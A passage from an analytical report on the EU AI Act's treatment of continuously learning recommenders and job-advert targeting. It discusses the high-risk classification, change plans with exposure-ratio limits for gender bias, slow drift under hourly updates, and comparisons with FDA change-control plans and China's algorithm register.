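The word "intended" excludes most feeds from the high-risk category. Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider states in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. X offers its feed as a way to find interesting posts, so the experiment in which its algorithm changed people's opinions on policy would not make the feed high-risk.

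In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add the recommenders that the largest social media platforms use for user-uploaded content to the AI Act's list of high-risk systems. This would have covered the feeds of TikTok, YouTube and X. Parliament argued that meeting the Act's requirements would also help these platforms fulfil their duties under the Digital Services Act.

The proposal failed in negotiations with the member states' governments. If it had passed, a company such as TikTok would have had to document which changes its feed could make by itself and how it dealt with feedback loops. The final law leaves these feeds to the DSA's yearly risk assessments.

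### Adverts for vacancies

Annex III lists the placing of targeted job adverts as part of recruitment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, include among their employment examples a system that shows vacancies to selected users on social media. Advertisers supply criteria such as age, education or sector, and the system decides which users to reach first. The Commission classifies this system as high-risk because people who never see a vacancy can't apply for it.

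| System | Commission's draft view |
|---|---|
| Targets adverts for vacancies at particular social media users | High-risk |
| Helps an employment agency match candidates to vacancies | High-risk |
| Places adverts that present an employer as a good workplace, without mentioning a vacancy | Not high-risk |
| Ranks vacancies for a jobseeker who runs the tool | Not high-risk |

The category is narrow, as the last two rows show. A jobseeker's own tool could learn to rank engineering vacancies lower for women, with much the same effect as a biased advert. The Commission excludes such tools because the candidate controls them and they operate outside the employer's selection process.

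The draft leaves open the harder case of a general advertising system that treats job vacancies like any other advert. A platform that markets a special product for recruiters has stated its purpose in its sales materials, but one that only sells employers ordinary adverts could argue that its system isn't intended for recruitment. The final guidelines would need to address this, because otherwise a platform could avoid the rules by dropping the special product and continuing to show the same vacancies.

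### A change plan for a system that learns from clicks

Suppose a social network sells targeted adverts for vacancies, and the model that chooses who sees them updates every hour. Qualified men and women each have a 2% chance of clicking on an advert for an electrician's job. The model first shows it to 500 of each. By chance, 14 men and 6 women click, so the model estimates rates of 2.8% and 1.2% and starts showing the advert mostly to men. A gap that large would arise by chance for roughly one vacancy in ten. Few women now see the advert, so the model gets little data to correct its estimate for women.

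Article 15(4) addresses this kind of feedback loop. The network could reduce it through exploration. The network also needs to measure the result, for example with an exposure ratio, which is the share of qualified women who see an advert divided by the share of qualified men who do. If 20% of each group see it, the ratio is 1.

The AI Act doesn't prescribe a form for the plan, but a first draft might look like this.

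| Part of the plan | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Embeddings and network weights; the inputs, ranking formula and purpose stay fixed |
| Permitted data | Clicks on job adverts by adult users in the EU over the past 30 days, after fraud checks |
| Exploration | 5% of displays go to randomly chosen qualified users |
| Accuracy limit | AUC of at least 74% on the latest day's adverts, compared with 76% at the assessment |
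| Group limit | No update may lower the exposure ratio by more than 0.5% |
| Stopping rule | If an update fails a test, the servers don't receive it and training stops |
| Rollback duty | Engineers restore the last version that passed every test |

To test each update, the network runs the old and new parameters on the same stored requests and compares who would see each advert. Using the same requests removes most of the chance variation caused by users differing from hour to hour. Makers of newer recommenders could use a similar release gate, but this one limits group differences as well as testing accuracy.

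The gender comparison is relatively easy, because many users state their gender in their profiles. Platforms often have no reliable data on ethnic origin or disability, and may be reluctant to collect it. Article 4a of the amended Act allows providers to use such sensitive data under strict conditions to find and correct bias.

### Seven hundred and twenty small steps

The group limit compares each update only with the one before, so it can miss slow drift of the kind described in the Cursor example. Suppose that each hourly update lowers the exposure ratio by 0.1%, a fifth of what the plan allows. After n updates, the ratio is

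0.999ⁿ.

| Time since the assessment | Updates | Exposure ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 | 0.999 |
| 1 day | 24 | 0.976 |
| 5 days | 120 | 0.887 |
| 10 days | 240 | 0.787 |
| 30 days | 720 | 0.487 |

Every update passes, but after a month, if 20% of qualified men still see the adverts, fewer than 10% of qualified women do. The accuracy limit probably wouldn't prevent this, since the model may still predict clicks just as well among the people who see the adverts.

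The remedy is again to compare updates with a fixed older version, here the one the provider originally assessed. With a minimum ratio of 0.90, update 106 would fail on the fifth day. The rollback duty would then restore update 105, whose ratio is 0.9003, and if training resumed with the same fault, the next update would fail too. Engineers should instead go back to a version from well before the limit was reached, such as one from the first day, and find the cause before they restart training, although this loses several days of learning.

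Averages can hide a different fault, which is that the system steers men and women towards different jobs. Suppose the network carries equal numbers of adverts for electricians and for carers. Women see 10% of the electrician adverts and 20% of the carer adverts, and men see the reverse. Both groups see 15% of all adverts, so the overall ratio is exactly 1 despite the difference within each occupation. The plan therefore has to set the limit for each occupation separately.

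The stored requests will go out of date as new vacancies appear, so the network also has to measure live exposure. If an hour's traffic includes 10,000 qualified women and 10,000 qualified men, and a fifth of each group see an advert, chance alone typically moves the ratio by about 2.8%, far more than a single update does. Averaging over a day of different users reduces this variation to about 0.6%, which is small enough to reveal a fall to 0.90.

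It is debatable whether the month of drift under the first plan amounts to a substantial modification. The provider could argue that it had planned every update. But it had only planned hourly changes of up to 0.5%, and had never assessed a system that showed vacancies to half as many women as men. The case for calling it a substantial modification seems stronger, because Article 43(4) exempts predetermined changes in performance as well as in the system itself. CERRE still thinks the Commission should consider having providers periodically check, as a backstop, whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification, though it notes that this would create extra work.

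### Who sets the limits

The practical case for the exception is strong. Without it, the network would need 8,760 assessments a year for hourly updates, or would have to freeze the model between occasional releases. It might then be slower to correct a known bias. CERRE similarly warns, about updates in general, that a broad reading of "substantial modification" could discourage providers from improving their systems. Planning ahead is also useful because engineers who have to write down a minimum exposure ratio must first decide what they would consider unacceptable.

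The danger is a plan so broad that it permits almost anything. CERRE observes that providers can choose strategically how widely to define the first assessment. A provider of recruitment software could promise only that its model will "adapt to user behaviour while maintaining appropriate performance", which would describe both the first and the thirtieth day of the example above. The Act lets providers of employment systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so no outside body has to approve the plan before release. A national regulator can demand the documents later, but by then the system may have been learning for years.

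A provider with a broad plan, such as one that allows the exposure ratio to fall to 0.50, would have to show that the system meets the high-risk requirements at that ratio. The plan would also be written evidence that the provider had accepted such a gap, and a planned change can still break discrimination law. The Act sets no numerical limits for accuracy or for differences between groups, so how far this restrains providers will depend on the missing standards and guidelines.

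The breadth of the plan also affects the provider's customers. Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the duty to assess it. If the original assessment covers a wide range of settings, a recruitment agency can adjust the system within that range, but the same adjustment might make the agency responsible for a new assessment if the original covers only one configuration.

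CERRE's paper had support or input from several of its members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a rule that exempts frequent updates. CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for its contents. The paper's reading of the exception follows the legal text closely, and the backstop would add to companies' duties, so the paper isn't simply a case for lighter regulation. Its advice that routine changes should normally stay outside the modification rules is more a matter of policy, so the companies' interest is more relevant there.

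### Experiments and connected systems

A plan for one learning system may not cover the experiments that providers run on it. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Providers of high-risk systems can run such tests under separate rules, which require a testing plan, registration, supervision by a regulator and the informed consent of the people involved.

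CERRE points out that an A/B test inside an existing service could count either as development of the new version or as deployment of a modified system. The distinction matters a lot for recommenders because their operators usually assign users to test groups without asking them. An operator could try to include its experiments in the original plan, but it would have to know in advance what kinds of versions it would test.

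Updates can also affect systems that nobody has changed. CERRE describes a hospital where one program estimates patients' surgical risk and others use the estimate to advise on anaesthetics and set alarm thresholds. A planned update makes the first program more accurate for elderly patients but slightly changes what its scores mean, so an alarm system that relied on the old scores may work less well.

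The same weakness exists in recruitment. If the network's model starts showing vacancies to younger people, the pool of applicants changes, and an employer's CV-ranking software may have to assess people unlike those its provider tested it on. Both providers could stay within their own plans while the hiring process as a whole becomes less fair.

### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar system for medical devices that contain AI. In December 2022 Congress gave it explicit authority to approve "predetermined change control plans". A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device, and can then make the approved changes without applying again.

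The FDA's guidance of December 2024 recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining method, the tests and how updates reach users. The sample plan above is similar, but the FDA reviews the limits before the device goes on sale, whereas the social network would set and assess its own.

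The guidance covers updates that software makes automatically as well as those that engineers make by hand, so it doesn't rule out continuous learning. The FDA has been cautious in practice. When it proposed such plans in 2019, it described the AI devices it had authorised by then as generally "locked", meaning their algorithms didn't change with use. The plans it has approved since appear mostly to concern retraining that the manufacturer tests before release. Approving batch retraining in advance is weak evidence that regulators can safely approve a model that updates every hour.

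Medical devices are also easier to test than systems that recommend job adverts. If a program looks for tumours in scans, the manufacturer can check each new version against cases that doctors have confirmed. Nobody can confirm which users should have seen a job advert, and the clicks depend on which users the system showed it to.

### China's register of algorithms

China regulates recommenders directly, including the short-video feeds that the AI Act leaves out. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. Providers whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file details with the government within ten working days of launch, including the algorithm's type, its field of use and a self-assessment report. In August 2022 the internet regulator published its first list of filed algorithms, 30 in all, among them the one behind Douyin's feed.

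If the filed details change, the provider has ten working days to update them. New parameters don't change the system's name, type or field of use, so they probably don't require a new filing. The deadline would make little sense if they did, because one stage of Douyin's recommender gets a new version every five to ten minutes, or 2,016 to 4,032 versions in two weeks.

Providers must also regularly review their algorithms, models, data and results. This duty fits online learning better because a review of results can detect a gradual change that would not appear in a filing. Providers may not design models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. But the rules set neither a review interval nor a measurable limit, so a provider that reviews its feed once a year and one that tests it every night could both claim to comply.

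The Chinese rules also require providers to let users turn off personalised recommendations and delete the labels the system uses to describe them. These controls could interrupt a rabbit hole that comes from a user's history, which a limit on parameter updates could not do.
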